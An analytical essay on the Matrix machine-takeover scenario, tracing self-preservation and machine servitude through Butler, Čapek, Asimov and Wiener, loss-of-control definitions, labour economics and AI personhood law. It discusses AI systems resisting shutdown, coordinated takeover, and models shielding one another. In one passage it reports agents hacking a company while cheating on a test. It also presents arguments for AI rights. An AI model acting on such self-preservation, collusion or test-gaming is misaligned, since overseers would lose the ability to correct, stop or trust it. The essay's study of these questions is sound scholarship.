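# Machine servants, self-preservation and the Matrix scenario of takeover

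## The scenario and the argument behind it

"The Second Renaissance" is a two-part animated short in *The Animatrix* (2003), an anthology that fills in the history behind the film *The Matrix* (1999). In the film, people unknowingly spend their whole lives in a computer simulation while machines rule the ruined world outside. The short explains how this happened. Its story, in which people build machines to serve them and the machines take over, is at least as old as *R.U.R.*, the 1920 Czech play that introduced the word "robot".

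By the middle of the twenty-first century, in this telling, people have built intelligent robots, many of them in human shape, and left all labour to them. The owners grow lazy and conceited, while the robots are content and, in the narrator's words, "loyal and pure". In 2090 a household robot called B1-66ER kills its owner, Gerrard Krause. The Wachowskis, who wrote and directed *The Matrix*, had already told this part in a 1999 comic, "Bits and Pieces of Information". According to the fan site Matrix Resolutions, a friend talks Krause into scrapping the robot for a better model while B1-66ER stands by holding a toilet brush. The robot kills Krause, several of his dogs and a man from the salvage firm. In court it testifies that it reviewed its entire performance record and could not reach Krause's conclusion. When its lawyer asks what it was thinking during the killing, it answers that it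 did not want to die.

At the trial, the prosecution argues that people may destroy their own property and that a machine has no human rights to prevent this. The defence compares the case to *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled in 1857 that no Black person could be a citizen. The story draws parallels with slavery throughout. According to Matrix Wiki, the robot's name, B1-66ER, alludes to Bigger Thomas, the Black protagonist of Richard Wright's novel *Native Son*. Barr, in *Bits and Pieces of Information*, an online guide that shares the comic's title, points to the pits all over the robot's surface as a sign of age and perhaps of mistreatment. Civil rights activists try to buy the robot from the state, but the state refuses and the court orders the robot's destruction.

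Robots and their human sympathisers take to the streets, and governments set out to destroy every robot. The survivors flee to the desert and found a state, Zero One. Human industry cannot compete with its factories, production moves there from all over the world, and stock markets crash. The United Nations prepares a blockade. The machines send ambassadors to ask for membership, but the UN turns them down, and in 2148 it bombs Zero One with nuclear weapons. The machines survive, declare war and win it, even though human leaders blacken the sky to cut off their solar power. Their envoy signs the terms of surrender at the UN and then blows up the building with the last human leaders inside. The machines wire the surviving people into power plants as living batteries and feed a simulated world into their brains to keep them quiet.

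ACMI, the Australian museum of film and television, sums this up as machines that desired autonomy and freedom and rose up against their masters. That summary omits most of what each side did. After the first killing, people purge, blockade and bomb the machines, while the machines leave, trade and apply to join the UN. A viewer might distrust a history that flatters the machines so much, and Matrix Resolutions argues that the narrator is a machine, citing its evident disdain for humans.

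Person (2003), reviewing *The Animatrix* for the science fiction magazine Locus, found the physics absurd because no metal survives the centre of a nuclear explosion and rain would soon wash the smoke out of the sky. Those mistakes do little to weaken the underlying argument, which would work as well with a different war and different weapons. Person's more serious complaint is that the film never explains how the robots came to have wills of their own. They serve contentedly for decades, then one kills to stay alive, and soon the rest are fighting for survival too.

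### Five premises

Underneath the plot is an argument that could apply to any economy running on machine labour. It has five premises:

1. Machines come to do most of the work.
2. They do it as a subordinate class, meaning a group of workers whom others own or command and who cannot leave.
3. They come to pursue their own survival.
4. This sets them against their owners, who lose control of them.
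5. The machines keep the defeated humans alive, use them and deceive them.

Each premise can be true while the next is false, and the film contains most of the examples. Machines can do most of the work without being anyone's servants. In Zero One's best years, they dominate world manufacturing as members of an independent state and sell to human customers. A servant class also need not care about its own survival. B1-66ER was the first robot to rise against an owner, so any robots that owners scrapped before 2090 presumably did not resist.

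Machines that do pursue their own survival may never come into conflict with anyone over it. A delivery robot that keeps its battery charged and stays out of traffic is protecting itself in ways its owner wants. Where interests do conflict, a bargain may be possible, like those proposed by the activists who offered to buy B1-66ER and by the ambassadors at the UN. Even without a bargain, the machines may lose. B1-66ER killed two men, but the state then put it on trial and destroyed it. The fourth premise therefore contains two claims, that owners and machines come into conflict and that the owners lose, and evidence for the first does not establish the second.

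Machines that had taken over could kill people or ignore them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, mentions that some experts give credence to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. Captivity in a simulation is a different outcome, so the Matrix scenario needs a separate argument for why the machines would keep people at all.

The scenario needs all five premises, so even modest doubts about each can make the whole unlikely. For illustration, if someone gave each premise a 70 per cent chance of being true assuming the earlier ones were true, the full scenario would have a chance of 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 per cent. A low estimate for the Matrix scenario does not rule out people losing control of machines that have no urge to survive, or of machines that nobody treats as servants.

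### Agents, goals and drives

B1-66ER is an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions over many steps to reach a goal. The word covers systems with different degrees of independence. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents already in use, includes only systems that can do most of a task independently, though they may still turn to a person for critical decisions. They must also be able to break a broad objective such as "make money" into smaller ones. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for agents, distinguishes this independence from the range of things an agent can do. The range depends on the agent's tools, while independence depends on how people configure the system. Siri and Alexa check with the user at most steps, while a coding agent can carry out a long series of actions from one instruction.

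At the end of 2026, AI agents do their most extensive work in software. Working alone or in large teams, they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. People and firms still own the agents, pay for the computers and decide what to ask for. This is well short of a machine-dominated economy, in which machines would do most of the productive work and make many of the decisions.

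Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead defines it as human-level performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks, which a system could achieve without being able to handle physical objects. The first premise does not strictly need AGI in either sense, because a large number of specialised machines, each good at only a few things, could together do most of the world's work.

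An agent's final goal is what it pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps with something else, as a person might want a driving licence in order to take a job. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued for two theses based on this distinction. The first is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The second, instrumental convergence, is that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar instrumental ones. Survival is a standard example, because an agent usually has to continue existing to achieve its final goal.

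Matrix Resolutions offers an explanation of this kind for B1-66ER. The robot's purpose was to serve its master, and it could not do so if it was destroyed. This fails to explain the killing of Krause, since a robot whose only final goal is to serve him gains nothing by surviving him. The explanation works better if the robot had a goal it could still pursue after his death, such as keeping the house clean, so what a machine will do to survive depends on its final goal.

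The word "wants" can mislead here because it may suggest that the machine has feelings. A drive is a persistent tendency to act towards some end, whether or not the machine feels anything. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) used the word for tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and this definition does not mention feeling. A chess program, for example, defends its king without any fear of losing it. Similarly, self-preservation in a machine means acting to remain in operation or to keep its goals from being changed.

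B1-66ER's statement that it did not want to die therefore combines two claims: that the robot acted to prevent its own destruction, for which the bodies are evidence, and that it was afraid. Its lawyer needed the second claim because he argued that a being which feels fear and a will to protect its life deserves to count as the equal of a human. The five premises depend only on the first, since machines that resist shutdown pose the same practical problem for their owners whether or not they experience anything. The deception in the last premise does not require experience either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and notes that its definitions assume nothing about consciousness. A takeover could happen whether or not machines can suffer, though the answer matters a great deal to whether owning them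 is wrong.

### Misalignment, loss of control and takeover

A misaligned system pursues goals that the people responsible for it do not want. It need not be malicious, but calling it misaligned always implies someone whose intentions count. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, take the developers' point of view, but a machine could do exactly what its developers intended and still act against its user. They also distinguish alignment from control. In their account, a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but good enough safeguards may also keep a misaligned one under control.

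Loss of control is the state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace the machines they depend on. Published definitions differ mainly in how severe the loss must be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Krause lost that ability over B1-66ER while the robot was killing him. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts only cases in which systems are outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The killing does not meet that standard, because the police were able to arrest the robot, and humans lost control in this sense only with the war.

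*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that being in control means being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can therefore lose control without any machine gaining it, because disruption alone may put their goals out of reach. On this definition, the human governments in the film were losing control when Zero One's exports wrecked their economies, years before the first bomb and while no machine gave them orders. The definition is broad, and the paper accepts that losses of control in this sense have been possible for a long time. It is useful here because it shows that economic decline can deprive people of something that matters even if every machine remains obedient.

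Uuk and colleagues also draw on a distinction between active and passive loss of control. In the active form, AI systems get around or oppose human oversight. In the passive form, people hand over important decisions because they trust the results or because their competitors are doing the same, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. The third and fourth premises describe the active form, which *The Matrix* and its prequel have made familiar.

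Takeover is narrower than loss of control. It means that machines hold the deciding power over human affairs, whether they gained it by force or gradually. A program that copied itself across the internet faster than anyone could delete it would be out of control, and might do great damage, without deciding anything about how people live. A gradual takeover might involve no such struggle, since governments and firms could keep handing one decision after another to machines until they had no workable way to take them back.

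## The machine as slave in Butler, Čapek and Wiener

Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* is the best-known early account of machines coming to rule people, and it involves no struggle. Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, published it as a letter in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* in June 1863. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing far faster than plants or animals. Human demand took the place of natural selection, because people kept and improved the machines that served them best. Each improvement made machines more powerful and better able to regulate themselves, and Butler expected self-regulation to become for them what intellect is for people.

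Butler expected people to serve machines more and more, because machines need fuel, repairs and someone to build their successors. He already saw men "bound down as slaves to tend them". He thought humans would end up like horses and dogs, treated kindly because their owners need them. The machines in his letter have no desires of their own, and they become dominant because people find them useful.

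Butler closes by calling for the destruction of every machine. He adds that if people object that this is impossible, they prove that human servitude has already begun. Much of the letter is a joke, as when he regrets that a fertile union between two steam engines still looks remote, but this last step is a real argument. It proves less than he says. A society that cannot give up all its machines at once depends on them as it depends on farmland, and a mill owner can still scrap any particular engine. But that dependence does prevent people from giving up machines altogether, which they would need to do if machines as a whole turned out to be harmful.

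Butler enlarged the letter in 1865 and worked it into his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that has destroyed most of its machinery after a scholar persuaded people that machines would supplant them. He also used a second article, which he had written from a different point of view, for a rival scholar's reply that machines are extra limbs kept outside the body, so a spade can no more enslave its owner than an arm can. The two scholars disagree about whether machines could ever have ends of their own. In Butler's version of evolution they have none, because human buyers do all the selecting.

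### The revolt in *R.U.R.*

Karel Čapek gave the machine servant its modern name in *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, published in Prague in 1920 and in English in 1923. Dictionaries usually derive "robot" from *robota*, a Czech word for forced labour, especially the days of work that serfs owed their lords until the Austrian Empire abolished the duty after the revolutions of 1848. *Prove You're Not a Robot* (Bolton, 2024) doubts that the word came so directly from *robota*. Čapek recalled that he had considered calling his workers *Labori* but found the name bookish, and that his brother Josef suggested "robots" instead. Josef may simply have been replacing a Latin root with a Slavic one. Čapek was nonetheless already thinking about servitude. In a book review written six months before the play appeared, he described machines as "slaves of iron" that had made human slaves unnecessary.

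The robots in Čapek's play are made of flesh. A factory on a remote island makes them from an artificial living substance at $150 each, clothes included. The engineer who designed them left out everything that does not help with work, such as the ability to feel happy or play the piano. The robots also do not care what happens to them. When a visitor, Helena Glory, asks the robot typist Sulla whether she would let herself be cut to pieces, Sulla says yes and adds that she would stop moving.

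The revolt breaks out ten years later, after a series of human decisions, the first of which is to make robots feel pain. Because they feel almost nothing, robots break their fingers and smash their heads in the machinery, so Dr Gall, the head of research, is making pain nerves for them as "an automatic protection against damage". Higbie (2012), in *Why Do Robots Rebel?*, treats "Robot's Cramp", a fit in which a robot throws down its work and gnashes its teeth, as an unintended result of the new nerves. In the 1923 text, however, the managers describe these fits before Gall mentions that he is still working on the nerves. Some robots therefore stop working before they can feel pain. The managers attribute the fits to a mechanical fault and send the affected robots to the stamping mill.

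Helena, who has married the general manager, begs Gall to give the robots souls, hoping that robots more like people would not hate people. He later alters a few hundred of them in secret, chiefly by raising their "irritability". One of these, Radius, smashes statues and refuses to work. He tells Helena that he wants no master, and then that he wants to be master over people. Survival has little to do with his rebellion, since he asks to go to the stamping mill. He trembles and his heart flutters when Gall describes how painful the mill will be, but this fear did not stop him from rebelling.

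People also supply the weapons. When American workers attack the robots replacing them, others give the robots firearms to use against the workers, and governments later buy robots as soldiers. A newspaper in the play reports that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 civilians in occupied territory, evidently on their commander's orders. Finally, robot workers, sailors and soldiers set up an organisation at Le Havre. Robots seize guns, telegraphs, railways and ships, and issue a manifesto ordering robots everywhere to kill all humans, preserve the factories and return to work.

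As the robots surround them, the managers argue over who is to blame. Gall blames his alterations to the robots. Busman, the business manager, calculates that there is only one altered robot for every million ordinary ones and concludes that the alterations hardly matter. He blames the number of robots, which was determined by customers' demand. Froese's *What is 'the Secret of Life'?* compares this to a sandpile model in which a tiny disturbance can set off a large avalanche.

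A hundred million robots that want nothing have no reason to start a revolt, but the few altered ones could supply the wish to rule. The rest may have needed only their existing training to join, since human armies had taught them to kill on command and the manifesto reached them as an order. Čapek does not say this explicitly, but if it is right, the robots' obedience helped make the revolt possible, because robots with no will of their own can take orders from a rebel as readily as from an owner.

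In Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the robots' wish to rule comes first, and survival becomes their main concern only after they have won. Helena has burned the formula for making them, and within twenty years none will be left, so they beg Alquist, a builder and the only man they spared, to teach them to multiply. In the argument behind *The Matrix*, by contrast, a drive to survive leads to the war.

### Radius and Hegel's master

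Kinyon (1999), in *The Phenomenology of Robots*, explains Radius's ambition through the German philosopher Hegel's account of master and slave. For Hegel, a being becomes fully conscious of itself only by winning recognition from another. Two such beings therefore fight, risking their lives, until one gives up in order to live and becomes the slave. But the master then comes to depend on what the slave makes, while the slave gains skill and independence by working on things. Radius makes a similar point when he tells Helena that robots do everything and people only give orders. Kinyon also notices that when Radius declares his wish to be lord of humans, he adds the pronoun *já*, "I", which Czech grammar does not require.

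On this reading, Radius defeats his own purpose by killing everyone, because the dead cannot recognise him as their lord. He needed to keep people alive and conscious and take away only their independence. The machines in *The Matrix* come closer to this, but most of their captives do not know who rules them and so cannot recognise the machines as masters.

Kinyon's reading fits the dialogue, and Čapek knew Hegel's philosophy, having criticised it in his doctoral dissertation. The reading is less useful for explaining why a machine would rebel, because Hegel starts with beings that already crave recognition, and Radius appears to have acquired that craving through Gall's alterations. Hegel's account also gives a reason to doubt that a wish to live makes a slave dangerous. His slave submitted because he valued life too much to go on fighting, and a robot that dreads the stamping mill might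 obey for the same reason.

A second robot leader, Damon, whom the 1923 English version leaves out, discovers the wish to live much later. After the massacre he orders Alquist to dissect living robots in search of the lost formula, and Alquist chooses Damon. Damon asks why it should be him, but he goes. Under the knife, with no human owner left to resist, he stammers that he wants to live. Kinyon sees this as the moment he becomes an individual, torn between himself and the group.

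### A play about workers

The play's first reviewers wrote more about labour than about Hegel. Higbie surveyed reviews, letters to editors, union journals and cartoons, most of them American, and found that writers commonly saw the robots as factory workers. The play reached New York in October 1922, five years after the Russian Revolution. John Corbin of the *New York Times* thought it evoked "the Russian experiment" and saw mechanised people as the real enemy of civilisation. William Perlman, a reader in Brooklyn, blamed reformers who built libraries for workers whose employers told them not to think.

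Labour writers were more sympathetic. Rosa Knuuti, writing for the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, interpreted the "people" the robots kill as the ruling class. The electrical workers' journal reported that the robots had "formed a union". Writers who saw the robots as workers could argue about whether the revolt was monstrous or admirable without asking how a machine could come to want anything.

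That meaning faded as robots came to be portrayed as metal machines. On the New York stage in 1922 they wore matching uniforms and angular haircuts, but by 1929 they had riveted helmets. During the Depression, unions used the mechanical robot as a symbol of unemployment, and in 1931 the musicians' union ran advertisements against the "Robot" that was replacing live music in cinemas. The *New York Times* remarked in 1933 that the word had once meant men reduced to machines and now meant machines raised almost to the level of humanity.

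Higbie gives part of the credit to labour writers, who had opposed the portrayal of workers as a mindless mass, and the rest to business's power to shape how people imagined industry. His evidence is strongest for people who wrote for newspapers and union journals, and weaker for ordinary theatregoers. Still, it helps explain how later robot stories could keep the uprising without the workers whose grievances had been the reason for it.

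People still used the language of slavery after the change. In 1926 General Electric told Americans, in an advertisement headed "Slaves", that electric motors were their slaves.

### Asimov's Third Law

Isaac Asimov, an American science fiction writer, treated self-preservation as a design choice and ranked it below human safety and obedience. In his short story "Runaround" (1942), manufacturers build three laws into every robot. Under the First Law, a robot may not harm a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the others. Like Gall's pain nerves, the Third Law keeps a useful machine in working order, but a robot that follows all three laws will still go to the stamping mill if its owner orders it to.

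"Runaround" shows how the ranking can go wrong. On Mercury, a man casually orders a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool in a dangerous area. Because Speedy was expensive, his makers have strengthened his Third Law, which tells him to protect himself. At a certain distance from the pool, the weak order and the strengthened law balance, and Speedy runs in circles until another man puts himself in danger, which triggers the First Law.

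As the laws are worded, any order outranks any danger to the robot. In Speedy's case, both vary in strength, so a large enough danger can cancel an order. To make obedience reliable, the builders would have to ensure that no danger, however great, could cancel an order. They would also have to keep the Second Law working, because a robot that had lost it would still protect itself.

### Wiener's two arguments

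Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, turned the story into an argument about real technology. In a 1949 warning that Vice quotes, he wrote that "every degree of independence we give the machine is a degree of possible defiance". Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, cites Butler's prediction and gives two reasons to take it seriously. The first compares machines to slaves and has four premises:

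1. People want a slave to be intelligent, so that he can help with their tasks.
2. They also want him to be subservient.
3. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."
4. Machines are becoming more efficient and operating at a higher psychological level.

Wiener concludes that the rule of machines is coming nearer. His argument depends almost entirely on the third premise, which he supports only with the example of a clever Greek philosopher enslaved to a less intelligent Roman. He supposes that such a slave must often have dominated his master's actions, but he names no actual case. Even if he is right, the Greek had wishes that his intelligence helped him act on, and a machine may have no wishes.

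A weaker version of the premise is easier to defend. An owner gets little benefit from an intelligent servant if he has to spell out every step, so he leaves some decisions to the servant, who may then do something the owner would not have chosen. That freedom makes defiance possible, but a servant with no wish to defy anyone would use it to serve better. He might still end up running the household because his advice was always good and his master stopped questioning it, which would be closer to Butler's future than to Čapek's.

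Wiener's second argument is about speed and doesn't depend on the comparison with slaves. His example is a checkers (draughts) program that improved by comparing the games it had won with those it had lost. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer. Wiener argues that people may come to understand what such a machine is doing only after it has finished.

Controlling a machine requires timely information as well as the power to intervene. Wiener compares the operator to a patient with sound muscles who cannot stand because he cannot feel his body's position. When a machine works faster than its operators can follow, he writes, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

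This is dangerous only if the machine does something its operators do not want, and Wiener thinks a badly chosen purpose is enough to cause that. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points in a war that the nation does not survive. Wiener therefore wants people to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

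The Greek slave dominates his master because he is not subservient enough, while the bottle factory ruins its owner by doing exactly what he programmed it to do. The factory is the stronger argument because it works even if the machine has no motive beyond following its instructions.

Speed is not always to blame, however. The unsold bottles pile up over months, and regular visits to the warehouse would have saved the owner. When a machine is too fast to watch, people can install automatic controls such as fuses, but these work only against dangers that someone has foreseen. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said that computers might get the upper hand and called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness".

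### Does intelligence supply a motive?

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. He insisted, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, that a machine "does not possess a will". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer has specified. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, praised a different paper of Wiener's as level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 article.

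Samuel's reply is effective against the comparison with slaves, because making a checkers program more intelligent will help it win but will not by itself give it any other goal. Froese also doubts the comparison. He argues that robots do not care about anything, and that what they do counts as success or failure only to the people watching. He suggests that things matter to a living being because it has to keep itself going and may always fail. On this view, Čapek was right to make his robots from living matter.

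But a drive does not require caring. The psychologist Steven Pinker credits Wiener with helping to explain purposes and goals in terms of feedback and control. A thermostat, which keeps bringing a room back to the set temperature, is a simple example.

Samuel's mention of subsidiary intentions also allows for a machine to have a motive. By the reasoning of instrumental convergence, one such intention could be to stay in operation, but only if the machine already has a goal. A more intelligent machine would then be better at working out what that goal requires, including things its programmer never considered. Samuel relied on programmers to set the rules in advance, but his own program learned to play checkers better than he could while following the rules he had given it.

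## Would machine workers form a subordinate class?

Once a machine can do a job as well as a person, an employer has no reason to pay the person more than the machine costs. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour, and an AI system can do the same hour's work with four hours of chip time, which rents for $2 an hour. The machine costs $8, so a bookkeeper who wants to keep the job has to accept $8 or less. If the rent falls to $1 an hour, the maximum wage falls to $4.

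At first the employer saves $22 on every hour of bookkeeping. Rivals will soon do the same and cut their prices, so customers will probably get much of that saving. The owner of the chips has a more secure income. If electricity and wear come to 50 cents per chip-hour, the owner keeps $6 of the $8, and the machine gets only its upkeep.

The ceiling is higher if somebody still has to check the machine's work. If an accountant who charges $60 an hour needs 20 minutes to check the books, the ceiling rises from $8 to $28, and the bookkeeper can keep almost the old wage. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of human verification, rather than the cost of automation, will limit growth, so people will still be needed to check work and accept liability for it. That holds only until machines can check each other's work well enough to satisfy whoever pays for the mistakes.

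### Two models of a machine economy

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what the wage ceiling would do to a whole economy. He assumes that AGI exists, in the sense that some finite amount of computing is enough to do any valuable work, from accounting to therapy. He also assumes that the stock of computing grows without limit and that markets are competitive, so that workers and computers each earn what they add to output. For any task, the amount of work done is

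X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the computing spent on the task, and α is the computing it takes to match one unit of human labour. Because the two terms add up, an hour of human work is worth exactly the computing it saves.

Some tasks hold back growth unless the economy does more and more of them. Restrepo suggests that these may include producing energy and advancing science. Machines eventually take on all of these tasks, because the supply of human labour is fixed. People may keep other work to themselves, perhaps in hospitality or the arts. But their wages there stay below the cost of automating the work, because if they rose above it, somebody would automate it.

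In the long run, no worker can earn more than the value of the computing that would replace them at their hardest task. That value stays above zero because computing always has other profitable uses. But total wages reach a limit while output keeps growing with the stock of computing, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero and the owners of computing receive nearly all income.

Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain, 10²¹ for all the world's computers, and 10⁵⁴ for what may eventually be possible. Eight billion brains would be negligible compared with the last figure. But by these estimates, existing computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, so labour's share could take a long time to collapse unless most jobs need far less computing than a brain performs.

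Restrepo also proves that total wages end up higher than they were before AGI. Otherwise, some workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. The proof assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce inputs. If data centres outbid the zone for land or energy, wages could fall, although landowners would gain. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that physical work is more expensive to automate than mental work and finds that labour can then keep a lasting share of income. This result depends on people continuing to do some of the physical work that growth requires, which Restrepo's assumptions rule out.

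Robin Hanson, also an economist, describes an economy with a different kind of machine worker in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes that engineers learn to scan individual human brains and run them on computers before anyone builds AGI by other means. Because these emulations, or "ems", are as easy to copy as other software, competition pushes their wages down to roughly the cost of the hardware they run on. Ems, most of them copies of a few hundred very productive people, do almost all the work, while ordinary humans live on their investments if they have any.

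An em has a human mind, so it wants to stay alive from the start, and Hanson does not have to explain where that wish comes from. He also treats ems as workers who can earn a wage. In Restrepo's model, machines are equipment, and their owners collect the income. An em on a subsistence wage may be little better off than an owned one, because the money goes on its hardware either way, but a free em could at least change employers. Economics alone does not determine which of these situations machines will be in, because a machine's ability to have an income or leave a job depends on the law.

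### Property without wages or exit

The law treats AI systems as property. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that under present rules an AGI would have no rights or duties, and the company that owned it could reprogram it or turn it off. Such a system cannot earn a wage, enforce a contract or leave to work for somebody else. A customer who "hires" an AI agent is buying a service from its owner.

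Some American states have now passed laws to keep AI from becoming a legal person. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that legislators in 12 states have introduced such bills since 2022, and that the bills have become law in four: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Idaho's law predates ChatGPT and also bans personhood for animals and environmental entities, which were the main concern at the time. Tennessee's bill, which FastDemocracy (2025) has tracked since its introduction, became law in April 2026 and excludes AI, software and "any type of machine" from the state code's definition of "person".

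These laws have little immediate effect, because AI systems had no rights to lose. They mainly prevent judges from recognising any in future. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), none of the laws or bills in nine states has an expiry date, and the Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law in court, arguing that it violates the separation of powers.

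Ohio's *H. B. No. 469*, a bill in the General Assembly, would bar AI systems from owning anything or managing a company. Whatever an AI system generated would belong to the person responsible for it, and its owner or user would be liable for any harm it caused. The bill would also declare all AI systems "nonsentient" for legal purposes, though this would not affect whether they are actually sentient.

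Many supporters of these laws are worried about human wrongdoing. If machines could be found guilty, their owners might blame them to avoid responsibility. LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* reports that Adrielle Camuel, a state representative, has requested a bill for 2027 to stop people from escaping criminal responsibility by blaming an AI system.

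Delaware, where many American companies register, is considering a new kind of company managed by an AI agent. State officials and the firm Norm Ai announced the idea in Fortune (2026), and WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reports that legislators may take up the draft in January 2027. The company could own property and sue. The draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would give the profits to a single member, either a person or a firm. Firms in the trial programme would have to show that they could terminate the agent. The agent would therefore have a manager's powers, but others could still dismiss it or shut it down.

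In *The Rights Monster* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre argue that this still goes too far. They think such a company would give the agent a corporation's rights in practice, and that further rights would follow until people lost power to machines. They object to what the agent could do with the company's property, so their objection applies no matter who receives the profits.

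### Position, interests and joint action

Machine workers already share the position that makes a subordinate class, because they are property and cannot leave. But a group that shares a position may be able to do little about it. Karl Marx wrote in 1852 that French smallholding peasants lived in similar conditions but had so little to do with one another that they formed a class only as potatoes in a sack form a sack of potatoes. To revolt as a class, machines would need common interests and some way of acting together.

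Copies of one model come closest to meeting those conditions. They usually have the same owner, and their shared training has given them the same tendencies. But their tasks can set them against each other, as when one copy bargains for the buyer of a house and another for the seller. They also compete for the same chips if each aims to keep itself running. If they instead aim to preserve the model they all run on, they share a goal, and a copy may lose little when someone shuts it down.

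Human strikers have to find one another, agree on a plan and trust that the others will keep to it. Copies of a model may not need to do any of this, because they will often make the same choice when they face the same situation. Claudio Zucca points out that when many AI entities run on one model, a single defect can cause accidental harm through all of them at once (abstract in Solum 2026, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*). A tendency to resist shutdown could appear across millions of copies in the same way. Uniformity also helps owners, who can test one copy to learn how the others are likely to behave and can correct them all with a single update.

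Models from rival firms share a legal status but otherwise have less in common. Each works for its own company, which may retire it when customers switch to a competitor's model. Human workers at rival firms also compete, but they have been able to form unions because they all needed food, rest and money before those firms existed. Instrumental convergence suggests that models with different goals might also share an interest in staying in operation. But that shared interest would not make two models allies if there were only enough computing power for one of them. They would have a better reason to cooperate over something they could all benefit from at once, such as a law against deleting models.

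A system without lasting memory would find it even harder to organise. When its session ends, it keeps no record of how its owner treated it or of any plan it made with another machine. Hoel and Aguirre argue that a person must be an enduring subject of experience, and that AI systems are moving away from this as they come to resemble swarms. They are writing about what deserves rights, but a swarm would also have trouble recognising itself as a class with a history. However, memory can be stored outside the model. Agents on long jobs can keep notes in files that another copy can read, and any tendencies produced by training are present in every new session.

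Machines can act together. WHYY reports that in July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The agents were cooperating to get a good result, and nothing in the episode suggests they cared about the position of machines in general. Experiments in which models protect other models from shutdown are closer to solidarity, but separate evidence is needed to establish why the models do it.

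Hanson expects the copies of each em to form a clan whose members trust each other far more than outsiders. If something similar happened with AI models, machine workers might split into several groups, each loyal to copies of its own model, instead of forming a single class.

### The case for ownership and the case against

Whether it is wrong to keep machines in this position is a separate question from whether they would resist it. In a 2010 essay with the deliberately provocative title "Robots Should Be Slaves", the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that robots should be servants people own. She reasons that because people design robots, they determine the robots' goals, directly or indirectly. If a design would create a robot to which people owed something, she argues, they should choose another design. For example, if a robot's memory is backed up, its owner has no reason to risk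 a life by carrying it out of a burning house.

Bryson's position also keeps responsibility with companies and the people who run them. A company can pay damages and a director can go to prison, whereas punishing a robot would protect nobody if its maker carried on as before. People may also give machines time and affection that other people need.

Her advice is hard to follow because developers train current AI systems instead of specifying each of their tendencies, and they have no agreed test for whether the result is conscious. The Regulatory Review mentions a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI systems will have some kind of inner experience within a decade. Hoel and Aguirre think current systems are unlikely to be conscious. They recommend building networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible and keeping them under human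 control, which is a version of Bryson's solution. This would settle the matter only for someone who thinks moral claims depend on consciousness.

In *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, an essay on an online forum, Matthew Barnett argues that the legal status of AIs is "functionally equivalent to slavery" because others control them completely. He argues that adults need protection from cruelty but also the freedom to choose their work, earn money and own things, and that societies that denied people these freedoms usually classed them as slaves or prisoners. He thinks AI systems will resemble adults more than animals or children as they become able to plan and negotiate. He also expects economic rights to make violent conflict less likely.

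Barnett is right that AI systems cannot legally own property or resign, but the same is true of a tractor. His comparison holds only if AI systems have preferences that being owned frustrates. Barnett thinks preferences shown in an agent's behaviour can be enough, whether or not the agent feels anything. A reader who thinks only feeling matters will reject the argument, even if they accept his account of the law. One commenter on the essay doubted his hope that machines and people will get along because they can talk and trade, since slaveholders in North America could talk to the people they enslaved.

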